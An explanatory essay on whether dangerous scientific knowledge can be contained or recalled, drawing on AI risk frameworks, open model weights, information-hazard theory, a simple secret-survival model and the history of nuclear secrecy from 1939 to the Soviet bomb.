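# Historical evidence on whether dangerous scientific knowledge can be contained or recalled

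## What it means to contain, recall or lose knowledge

Since the 1930s, governments and scientists have tried many times to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, or to take it back once it was out. These attempts have covered nuclear physics, cryptography (the mathematics of codes) and research on influenza viruses. Some of this was dual-use research, which has beneficial uses but could also be used to cause harm. The methods ranged from a private understanding among a few physicists not to publish, to an American law that makes some information secret from the moment it exists. All these cases raise the question of whether knowledge can never be recalled once it is released, or whether how quickly and easily it spreads matters more than the release itself.

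The question has become pressing again because people who rank the risks of artificial intelligence give extra weight to harms that nobody can undo. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company tracks the most dangerous abilities of its models, sets five conditions for the closest tracking. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure would put it right. That wording dates from April 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model against its thresholds.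 The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, also lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) describes how reversible each of its eleven categories of harm is.

Such rankings often treat uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, as irreversible. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for instance, concerns help to a novice beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The argument for calling uplift irreversible is that a person cannot unlearn something on request. Whether that holds for help from AI models is disputed, and most of the relevant evidence predates AI.

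The argument treats the release of knowledge and the harm that follows as one event. Deaths in an epidemic are permanent, whoever caused them and however they learned to do it. But the release comes earlier, and there may be years before the harm in which people can still act. OpenAI's fifth condition concerns the harm, so the claim that the release could not be remedied either needs separate evidence.

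### What spreads

Knowledge takes several forms, which spread in different ways. Suppose a baker tastes a rival's loaf that is light and well risen but made without wheat. She doesn't learn the method, but she now has proof of possibility, the knowledge that something can be done, which gives people reason to look for a way to do it. If she gets the recipe, she has explicit knowledge, which is whatever people can write down, such as facts, designs, formulas and code. She can read in the recipe that she should knead until the dough is ready, but recognizing that point by touch takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on through practice and contact, not through documents alone.

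A friend may also hand her a jar of live sourdough starter. It raises bread for someone who could never have cultivated it, and she can divide it and give half away. Objects like this let people use knowledge they never acquire themselves. Software is the most familiar modern example, and the kind that worries governments most is the weights of an AI model, the long list of numbers that determine how it behaves. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run them. Once the weights are released, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users can copy, modify, retrain and pass on the model out of the developer's sight, and the developer cannot revoke their access. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that no method exists to roll back every copy, or even to ensure that every copy receives a safety update.

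Model weights also make it harder to separate written knowledge from practised skill. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed frontier model. But a test given to a language model can measure only the part of a skill that someone has put into words, so a high score does not establish that the model's user will be competent at laboratory work.

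None of these things makes a weapon on its own. Someone must also supply the complementary inputs, meaning the materials, equipment, money and staff needed to build one. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a bomb needs fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one. He puts this down to luck, since physics could have allowed a bomb that was easy to build.

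### Containment, delay, recall and loss

Containment means keeping knowledge within a chosen group. It is permanent only if the knowledge never leaks and nobody outside the group ever discovers it independently.

Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment about Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and asked colleagues not to publish on it. In the thought experiment, a nuclear bomb needs only common household materials. If Szilard keeps his reasons to himself, few colleagues will stop publishing, but if he explains them, he spreads the idea. A government that closed the physics departments would do no better, since the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. The measures meant to protect the secret would themselves show that such a bomb was possible. However, Bostrom designed the case so that complementary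 inputs offer no protection. With a real technology, outsiders who guess the secret may still be a long way from using it.

Containment that eventually fails may still have delayed the spread of a capability. The diffusion lag is the time between the first holder gaining a capability and a given other group gaining it. The same capability can have a lag of four years for a rival government and several decades for a gang. The adaptation window is the part of the lag in which defences can be built. If a laboratory gains a capability in January 2026, the people who would have to defend against it find out that June, and criminals gain it in January 2028, the lag is 24 months and the window is 19. "Adaptation window" is a variant of "adaptation buffer", which the policy researcher Helen Toner uses in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the gap between the best AI models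 and the widely available ones. Toner names two ways to lengthen the window, which are to delay the date on which the capability becomes widely available and to forecast it sooner so that defenders start earlier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes the present state of computer security as a brief "defender's window" before attackers have the same tools.

Recall means trying to withdraw knowledge after it has left the group. Friedrich Dürrenmatt's 1962 play *The Physicists* depicts a failed recall. As The New Atlantis' *The Physicists at Fifty* recounts, a physicist named Möbius hides in an asylum to keep his discoveries from the world and burns his notes, then learns that the asylum's director had already copied them. A real recall also has to reach every copy and every person who has read one, and whoever orders it rarely knows how many there are.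 Proof of possibility is even harder to withdraw, because a public effort to suppress a document confirms that it held something worth having. A recall that misses some copies may still delay access to the knowledge by making the remaining copies harder to find.

Knowledge of how to do something is lost when nobody can do it any longer, usually without anyone having planned the loss. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) explains how this can happen even to a nuclear weapons programme, which lasts only while people fund it, write the manuals, train recruits and keep the plants working. When that work stops, tacit knowledge fades, first in the people who held it and then in the institution. American warhead makers, for example, had to relearn how to make a material known as Fogbank. Loss need not be permanent, and Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state determined to rebuild,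 whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed.

### Two readings of irreversibility

Informational irreversibility is the claim that knowledge cannot be taken back once released. People who make this claim may mean either of two things, which lead to very different policies.

On the absolute reading, knowledge cannot be contained or recalled once it is released. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting one back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." In his thought experiment, even the collapse of civilisation would not erase the secret for good. Survivors would hand it down, and if they forgot it, their descendants would find it again as soon as they took up nuclear physics. Some writers on open weights describe release in equally absolute terms. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), nobody can recall or contain a model after its release,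 and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". If this reading is right, nearly all protective effort belongs before release, because little can be protected afterwards.

The rate reading focuses on how many people can use the knowledge, how soon and at what cost. Toner distinguishes the frontier of AI, which grows more expensive to reach, from any fixed level of ability, which grows cheaper. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Enforcing a permanent ban on a fixed ability would therefore mean watching more and more people, and the ban would work less and less well. She would rather slow the spread a little and use the time to build defences such as vaccines,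 disease monitoring and better-protected infrastructure.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, turns the same idea into an economic model. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, including some whom the authorities would never willingly allow to have it. Policing them becomes harder and may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, even if no rule has changed. Export controls and limits on rented computing raise the cost, which delays the spread but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma would use the delay to build safeguards around the complementary inputs, which may stay scarce after the models have become common.

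So the rate reading offers no more hope for secrecy in the long run, and the two readings are closer than their slogans suggest. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end if a defence becomes affordable or people lose the means to build the weapon. The readings differ mainly over the value of a delay, which depends on two factual questions.

The value of slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge depends partly on how many users it takes to do the damage. Most computer crime does more harm when more criminals take part, so a measure that doubles their costs or halves their number is valuable even if it stops nobody permanently. But Bostrom assumes that a few people would use a weapon capable of killing millions even if it ruined them. If he is right, and one person could use such a weapon alone, cutting the number of possible users from a thousand to ten would leave most of the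 danger. The value of delay also depends on whether a defence can be built in the extra time. Bostrom suspects that there may be no defence against nuclear weapons. Toner concedes that an adaptation window could be too short, or the defences too hard to put in place, and that her strategy may fail if AI advances very fast.

The debate on nuclear disarmament offers a more exact vocabulary. Irreversibility is the goal there, since diplomats want disarmament that states cannot easily undo. Ritchie adopts a distinction between "total" irreversibility, which no process can guarantee, and "adequate" irreversibility, which comes in degrees. He also cites an earlier study that placed disarmament measures on a scale by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. Released knowledge can be placed on a similar scale by how much effort it would take to stop a given group from using it. The European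 code's phrase covers both kinds of irreversibility, because it includes permanent changes and changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair.

### Why the known cases mislead

History should help decide between the readings, but secrets that get out leave newspaper stories, trials and memoirs, while secrets that hold leave very little, and outsiders may never learn that they existed. Any list of well-known cases therefore overstates how often secrecy fails. Suppose governments keep a hundred secrets and twenty get out. Historians hear of all twenty, but opened archives reveal only five of the eighty that held. The failure rate among the twenty-five known cases is then 80 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, so there is no simple way to correct for this bias.

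Archives fill some of the gaps in this evidence, but a file opened after forty years shows only that the secret lasted that long, and a secret that still holds today may get out next year. Containment can also be overestimated, because a government may count a secret as safe when a foreign intelligence service copied it long ago undetected.

Even in a famous case, it can be hard to judge whether containment worked. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that their writers disagreed about early atomic secrecy. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy, credited him with limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord was more sceptical and stressed how much Soviet spies had undermined the security of the wartime bomb project. More archival evidence would not fully settle the disagreement,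 because whether secrecy worked depends on what would have happened without it.

Lost knowledge, by contrast, is underrepresented in the historical record, because a loss is recorded only when someone misses what has gone. If a trade dropped a technique a century ago and nobody has wanted it since, historians have no case to write up. Recorded losses also tend to be ones that somebody had good reason to reverse, so they may make recovery look easier than it usually is. Because the record includes too many failed secrets and too few losses, it makes knowledge look more permanent than it is. Readers who rely only on famous examples will therefore tend to conclude, without good grounds, that knowledge can never be contained or lost.

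Theory can explain why knowledge should spread or stall. Case records and stories of loss can prove that an outcome is possible and trace how it came about. None of these sources yields a reliable rate. Measured delays come closest to providing one, but a delay can be measured in full only for capabilities that eventually spread. Experiments avoid much of the selection problem because researchers choose the people and the task before anyone knows the result, but the tasks must be safe.

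## Theories of how secrets spread and why written knowledge is not enough

An outsider who wants to copy a secret technology may lack the idea, the design, or the skill to make the design work. Most of the theory is about ideas and designs. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) names the ways they can cause harm, and defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

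A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from the general idea alone, because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Bostrom counts proof that something is possible, such as the first nuclear explosion, as an idea hazard. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who openly discuss the few that worry them most may save that person a long search.

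Secrecy can protect a blueprint, but not an idea that the whole world has seen demonstrated. It can even make an attention hazard worse, because people may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks what researchers can release on an eight-level scale, from a concept through detailed papers and trained models to a ready-made product. The less they share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the result. A researcher who publishes a finding but withholds the code therefore reduces the number of people who can use the idea, but does not contain it.

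Bostrom's later paper on the "vulnerable world" is more pessimistic about where such spread leads. It hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first acquires far stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

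"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" assumes that inventions cannot be undone. Bostrom compares them to balls that can be drawn from an urn but not put back, and he does not test this assumption against cases of lost technology. He does argue for the narrower claim that secrecy will not hold, and calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people can make the same discovery.

Bostrom says that a stopgap can still be useful. A one-month delay could matter if each month without a defence carries a serious risk. He also expects that some dangerous technologies would at first need special equipment and trained people, so only the staff of certain laboratories could use them for several years. Screening the staff would reduce the danger during that time.

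### Independent discovery

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic evidence that outsiders can find a secret for themselves, a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz, who each developed calculus, are the best-known pair. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. *A collection of existing parts* reports that in most cases the independent discoveries came within the same decade.

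The usual explanation for independent discovery is shared prior knowledge. People make new ideas largely by combining old ones, and those who have read the same books and are working on the same problem will often arrive at the same combination. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts how Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both reached the theory of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth. When a government keeps a discovery secret, most of the knowledge that led to it is therefore already public. Its rivals have the same textbooks and many of the same instruments, and they may be only one step behind.

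Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once are those that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished when he died. Other scientists made the same discoveries without knowing of his work, which is about as close as history comes to an experiment on perfect containment. But rediscovery could take a long time. Cavendish's measurements of 1781 anticipated the law of electrical resistance that Georg Ohm published in 1827, and most governments would be satisfied with keeping a secret for those 46 years.

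Merton (1963) observed that over a century and a half, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly put forward the idea of multiple discovery.

Such lists prove that independent discovery happens in many fields, sometimes quickly, but they cannot give the probability that outsiders will find a particular secret within, say, ten years. Ogburn and Thomas collected multiples and did not count discoveries made only once, so nobody can calculate a rate from their list. The count also depends on how loosely a compiler defines "the same" discovery, since two inventors of "the telephone" may have built different machines. To explain single discoveries, Merton argued that once a scientist publishes, rivals drop their own work on the problem, so a discovery that would have been a multiple is recorded as a single one. This must often be true, but it makes his thesis very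 hard to refute, because he can count almost any single discovery as a multiple that publication cut short.

Chance alone would lead scientists to make many of the same discoveries independently. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, no one would reach for about 368 of the apples, one man would reach for each of another 368, and two or more would reach for each of the remaining 264. These proportions came close to the numbers of double and triple discoveries that Merton had counted. So even if many discoveries are made more than once, more than a third of those within reach could still go unmade in any one period.

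### How long a secret might last

A simple model combines leaks with independent discovery. Suppose that *n* people keep a secret, that each of them leaks it at a rate of *p* a year, and that outsiders rediscover it at a rate of *r* a year. If all these events are independent and the rates never change, the rates add up to *np* + *r*, and the probability that the secret survives for *t* years is

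exp(−(*np* + *r*)*t*),

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The median life, by which half of all such secrets would be out, is 0.693 divided by (*np* + *r*).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real programme. With 100 keepers, a leak rate of 0.001 a year for each keeper (an average of one leak per thousand years) and a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year, the combined rate is 0.15 a year and the secret's median life is about 4.6 years. The table gives the median life in years for two rediscovery rates and three levels of security.

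| Rediscovery rate | Leak rate 0.001 | Leak rate halved | No leaks at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.30 a year | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Halving the leak rate adds more than two years when rediscovery is slow, but only about three months when it is fast. In the second row, even perfect security would keep the secret for less than two and a half years. Better security therefore helps most while outsiders are far from the discovery. Halving the number of people who know the secret has the same effect as halving the leak rate, although a project that tells fewer people will probably work more slowly.

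A secret can leak well before or after the median time. With the first set of numbers, about 14 percent of secrets would leak within a year, and about 5 percent would still be secret after twenty. Someone who looked only at the secrets that lasted might credit their keepers with unusual skill, even though luck alone would explain why they all lasted.

Some leaks are deliberate, and Bostrom points out that these become nearly certain as more people are able to act alone. If each of a hundred laboratories has a 2 percent chance of deciding to publish, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. This can happen even if they all mean well, because their judgments will differ and the laboratory that most underestimates the danger will be the one that publishes. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

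The model fails in several ways. Keepers are not independent, because they share managers, grievances and computer networks. One break-in can expose what all hundred know, while a loyal group may keep its secret for decades. The rates also change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a model of the same type, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that an old secret is as likely to get out next year as a new one. But rediscovery usually becomes easier as science advances, and proof that something can be done may suddenly make it much easier.

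Leaks may also go unnoticed and reach only some outsiders, as when a spy copies a design for one foreign government. In the model, the secret gets out at a single moment, but in practice different outside groups learn it at different times.

### Estimating the leak rate

Researchers have measured rediscovery for some software flaws, but figures for leaks are scarce. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) derived some from three exposed scandals to test popular conspiracy theories. The scandals were PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the use of unsound forensic evidence by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

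For each scandal, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave about 4 leaks per million people a year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gave nearly the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 245 per million.

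Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that at most 2,531 people could share a secret for five years if the chance of exposure was to stay below 5 percent. The limit fell to 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. A faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would very probably have come out within four years.

All three of Grimes's rates are well below the 0.001 in the worked example. If 100 people knew a secret and leaked it at these rates, and outsiders rediscovered it at a rate of 0.05 a year, its median life would be between 9 and 14 years. Rediscovery would end the secret more often than leaks would. This would be important for containment if the rates were sound.

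Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives good reasons to doubt Grimes's estimates of how often people leak secrets. Grimes counted everyone in an agency as a keeper of its secret, although most NSA employees may have known nothing of PRISM. He did this deliberately to get a cautious minimum, but the size of the error is unknown. If only 300 people knew of PRISM, the true leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher. His choice of cases has the opposite effect, making the rate look too high, because all three secrets came out. Grimes accepted that this bias was possible but thought his generous head counts more than made up for it.

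Hagen also addresses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, who revealed PRISM, had discovered what others were doing, as had the whistleblowers in the other two cases. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions concerned. A government protecting a secret may therefore need to count everyone who could discover it, a group that is larger than those cleared to know and much harder to count.

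Tuskegee is an odd case to include because, as Hagen notes, the researchers had published their results in medical journals. The facts were in print for years but had little effect until a whistleblower went to the press, and the resulting attention ended the study.

Grimes's mathematics drew criticism too. In a reader comment on the article, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that his formula for groups that shrink over time let the probability of exposure rise and then fall, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that three cases, one with a rate more than fifty times the others, could not support a general figure. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*, but the results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions rested, did not change.

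The small sample is one reason not to apply these rates to dangerous science, and the motives of the people involved are another. In all three scandals, the people who spoke out wanted to stop a wrong. A physicist who keeps a weapon design secret may believe that silence prevents harm, and could be far less likely to talk. The study is better evidence that the number of people keeping a secret affects its chance of leaking than it is for any particular leak rate.

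### Why a document may not be enough

Making a design work can take knowledge that isn't written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and his simplest example was that people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described watching a factory in Hungary install an imported machine for blowing light bulbs. An identical machine was running well in Germany, but the Hungarian one did not produce a single flawless bulb for a whole year.

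The sociologist Harry Collins studied the problem in laboratories. His article *The TEA Set* (1974) followed British scientists trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 after keeping it classified for about two years. The device suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

Every team that built a working laser had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Advice from a go-between who had read the papers and talked to the builders, but had never made the device work, was not enough. Contact usually had to continue for some time, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers, and some teams failed even with a good informant.

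Partly because of rivalry, scientists who answered questions honestly did not always volunteer everything they knew. But builders also left things out because they did not realise they mattered. For example, the length of certain electrical leads turned out to be critical, but some early builders had kept them short only because of where they had placed a component, so they could not have known to mention the length in a paper.

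Collins's evidence comes from interviews about one device in a small number of laboratories, and he could not randomly assign which teams had contact with a successful builder. The teams that visited one may also have been the most determined or the best funded, so contact may have mattered somewhat less than the pattern suggests. Still, these were trained physicists with proper equipment, copying a device that its inventors had openly described, so an amateur with a stolen document would presumably do worse. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later extended the argument to nuclear weapons.

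The survival model leaves out one stage of the diffusion lag, the time outsiders need to acquire tacit knowledge. In the example with fast rediscovery, halving the leak rate lengthened the lag by about three months. If outsiders who obtained only the documents needed a year to learn the skill, that would add about four times as much.

But there are three ways around this obstacle. The quickest is to hire someone who already has the skill. Companies do this constantly, and Bostrom lists hiring a rival's employees among the ordinary ways firms lose their advantages. Controls on documents can't stop a skilled employee from emigrating and taking the skill abroad.

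People can also write down more of the skill as they come to understand it. Once laser builders knew that the length of the leads mattered, they could put it in the instructions. Later, companies sold finished TEA lasers, and a buyer needed none of the builder's skill. Hagendorff expects the same "deskilling" in machine learning, as manuals and ready-made software let less experienced people do work that once required an expert.

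Outsiders who can neither hire an expert nor buy the product may still learn by trial and error. The Canadian inventors had nobody to teach them, and a team that follows them knows that success is possible. Learning this way takes time, materials and failed attempts, which a government can usually manage. A small group that has to hide its work may not be able to advertise for staff, order unusual parts or fail repeatedly without attracting notice, so a missing skill that delays a state by a year could stop such a group altogether.

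## Nuclear secrecy from 1939 to the first Soviet bomb

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. But in December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei with neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, a chain reaction would be possible.

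Szilard was by then in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, to say he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. After a long argument, Fermi asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers back.

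Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could keep going. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* knew of the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

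Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. The French knew of only two refugees behind the pact and doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also expected privately circulated copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news agency had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that a laboratory in Washington had already made the French group's discovery. In April the group published an estimate of the number of neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about the possibilities.

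Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded, but he may overstate how close it came. Popp and de Klerk (2023) report in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the German army's head of research ordered his staff to collect everything published on fission once the March results were published. Withholding the April paper might have delayed German interest but would probably not have prevented it.

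### The American silence of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld one of his papers in February 1940 and pressed a government committee on uranium to act. He suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who would be giving up publications before they had made their names. At a meeting in April, an admiral attending as an observer told the scientists that the government would do nothing and that they should impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

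In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had not realised that he was describing an easier route to a bomb. Then, in June, the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley on the discovery of neptunium, which forms in the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Its two authors had not seen the connection with fission. British scientists were so annoyed by the publication that they had their embassy protest.

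The issue reached Berlin by July or August. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had worked out for himself that summer that a reactor would yield a new explosive element, but he had picked the wrong one. Popp and de Klerk describe how he learned of his mistake from the issue. So a German had independently discovered the main idea of Turner's paper within months of its suppression. Germany nevertheless did no work on plutonium.

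Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, extended the secrecy about fission research to all American journals. In June 1940 he used his seat on a National Research Council committee to propose that journal editors send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers passed the harmless ones and withheld the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. The system covered all American publication on fission within a few weeks, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

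Breit's plan resembled Weisskopf's, but Breit had several advantages. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also spoke for an official body and needed agreement in only one country, where a single editor's office handled nearly all important physics papers.

### The withheld result on carbon

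The best candidate for successful secrecy is a measurement that Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson made in the spring of 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. He complied when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

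Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, calls the American paper on carbon probably the most important one that the physicists withheld. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite, a form of carbon. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough for key experiments. Quist believes the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had learned of the American result.

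Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that both sides had relied on the same faulty figure, which put their results off by about 20 percent. With that error corrected, the graphite that Walther Bothe tested in Heidelberg in January 1941 still absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite of 1942, because it contained too many impurities. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's output. Germany had received no American supplies of this kind since January 1940 and was short even of lower grades.

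The Germans also found out about the impurities. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, measured them in the spring of 1941, and an army review of February 1942 acknowledged them but concluded that nobody could make carbon much purer in practice. From the American figure, the Germans could at most have learned that better graphite was possible, not where to find it. Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly, because the army passed reports only to those it thought needed them.

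Popp and de Klerk reject the carbon story for a different reason. They cite a 1947 exchange in which Siemens told Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, that it could have made purer graphite. They also cite a later calculation that even Bothe's graphite would have worked in a larger reactor. They conclude that the scientists, and even the army, avoided success because it might have interested the Nazi leadership in a bomb. The project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the American one. Park and colleagues answer that a reactor using Bothe's graphite would have been impractically large. The motive is also hard to establish, because an army that wanted weapons it could use soon would also have kept the budget small and neglected experiments.

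Historians also disagree about whether Heisenberg knew how little material a bomb required. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes Thomas Powers's view that Heisenberg knew and concealed it. Others think he never worked it out, and Holloway mentions a middle position, that he was not eager enough to try. Secret recordings of the German physicists after Hiroshima count against Powers's view, because Heisenberg's first attempt at the calculation was badly wrong.

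The carbon figure stayed secret, so containment worked in that sense. But to use it, the Germans would also have needed the right raw material, the money and the will to build a bomb, and they probably lacked all three.

### What outsiders worked out from the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's biographical note on Flerov.

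Flerov was right, but Moscow already had much better evidence. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, had passed on a secret British report that judged a bomb feasible within a few years. According to Holloway, Soviet officials did nothing with it, partly because German troops were approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project, did not see the report until late 1942, about a year after Cairncross passed it on.

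Published work had alerted Soviet scientists too. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov wrote to the defence commissar, urging him to organise military work on atomic energy and citing research published mostly abroad. Two of Maslov's colleagues built on a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain who had wondered whether to publish it, to estimate how much material a bomb would need.

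The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, was no better hidden from physicists in the United States. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told senators in 1945 that probably every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what the laboratory was doing. They could see which colleagues had left for a remote part of New Mexico.

### What secrecy cost the project

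Inside the project, officials relied on compartmentalization, giving people only the information they needed for their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, became notorious for it, but Quist shows that civilian scientists had introduced the practice in 1940 to convince the armed services that they could be trusted with secrets. Alex Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of the project's workers knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of his history of nuclear secrecy.

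Szilard, who had done much to start the secrecy, told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalization had seriously delayed the bomb. He said that American scientists should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough of the rare, lighter form of uranium for a weapon. They learned this from the British in mid-1941, because British scientists were free to combine what they knew. He believed that without the restrictions the United States would probably have had bombs a year earlier, before the invasion of Europe in June 1944.

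Nobody can check that estimate, and even with a sound calculation in 1940, the separation plants would still have had to be built. But Quist supports the general complaint, as he thinks the secretiveness of two officials probably delayed the American effort significantly. One failed to circulate a draft of the British report. The other, Breit, later resigned from a post in the project partly because he thought his colleagues were too lax about security.

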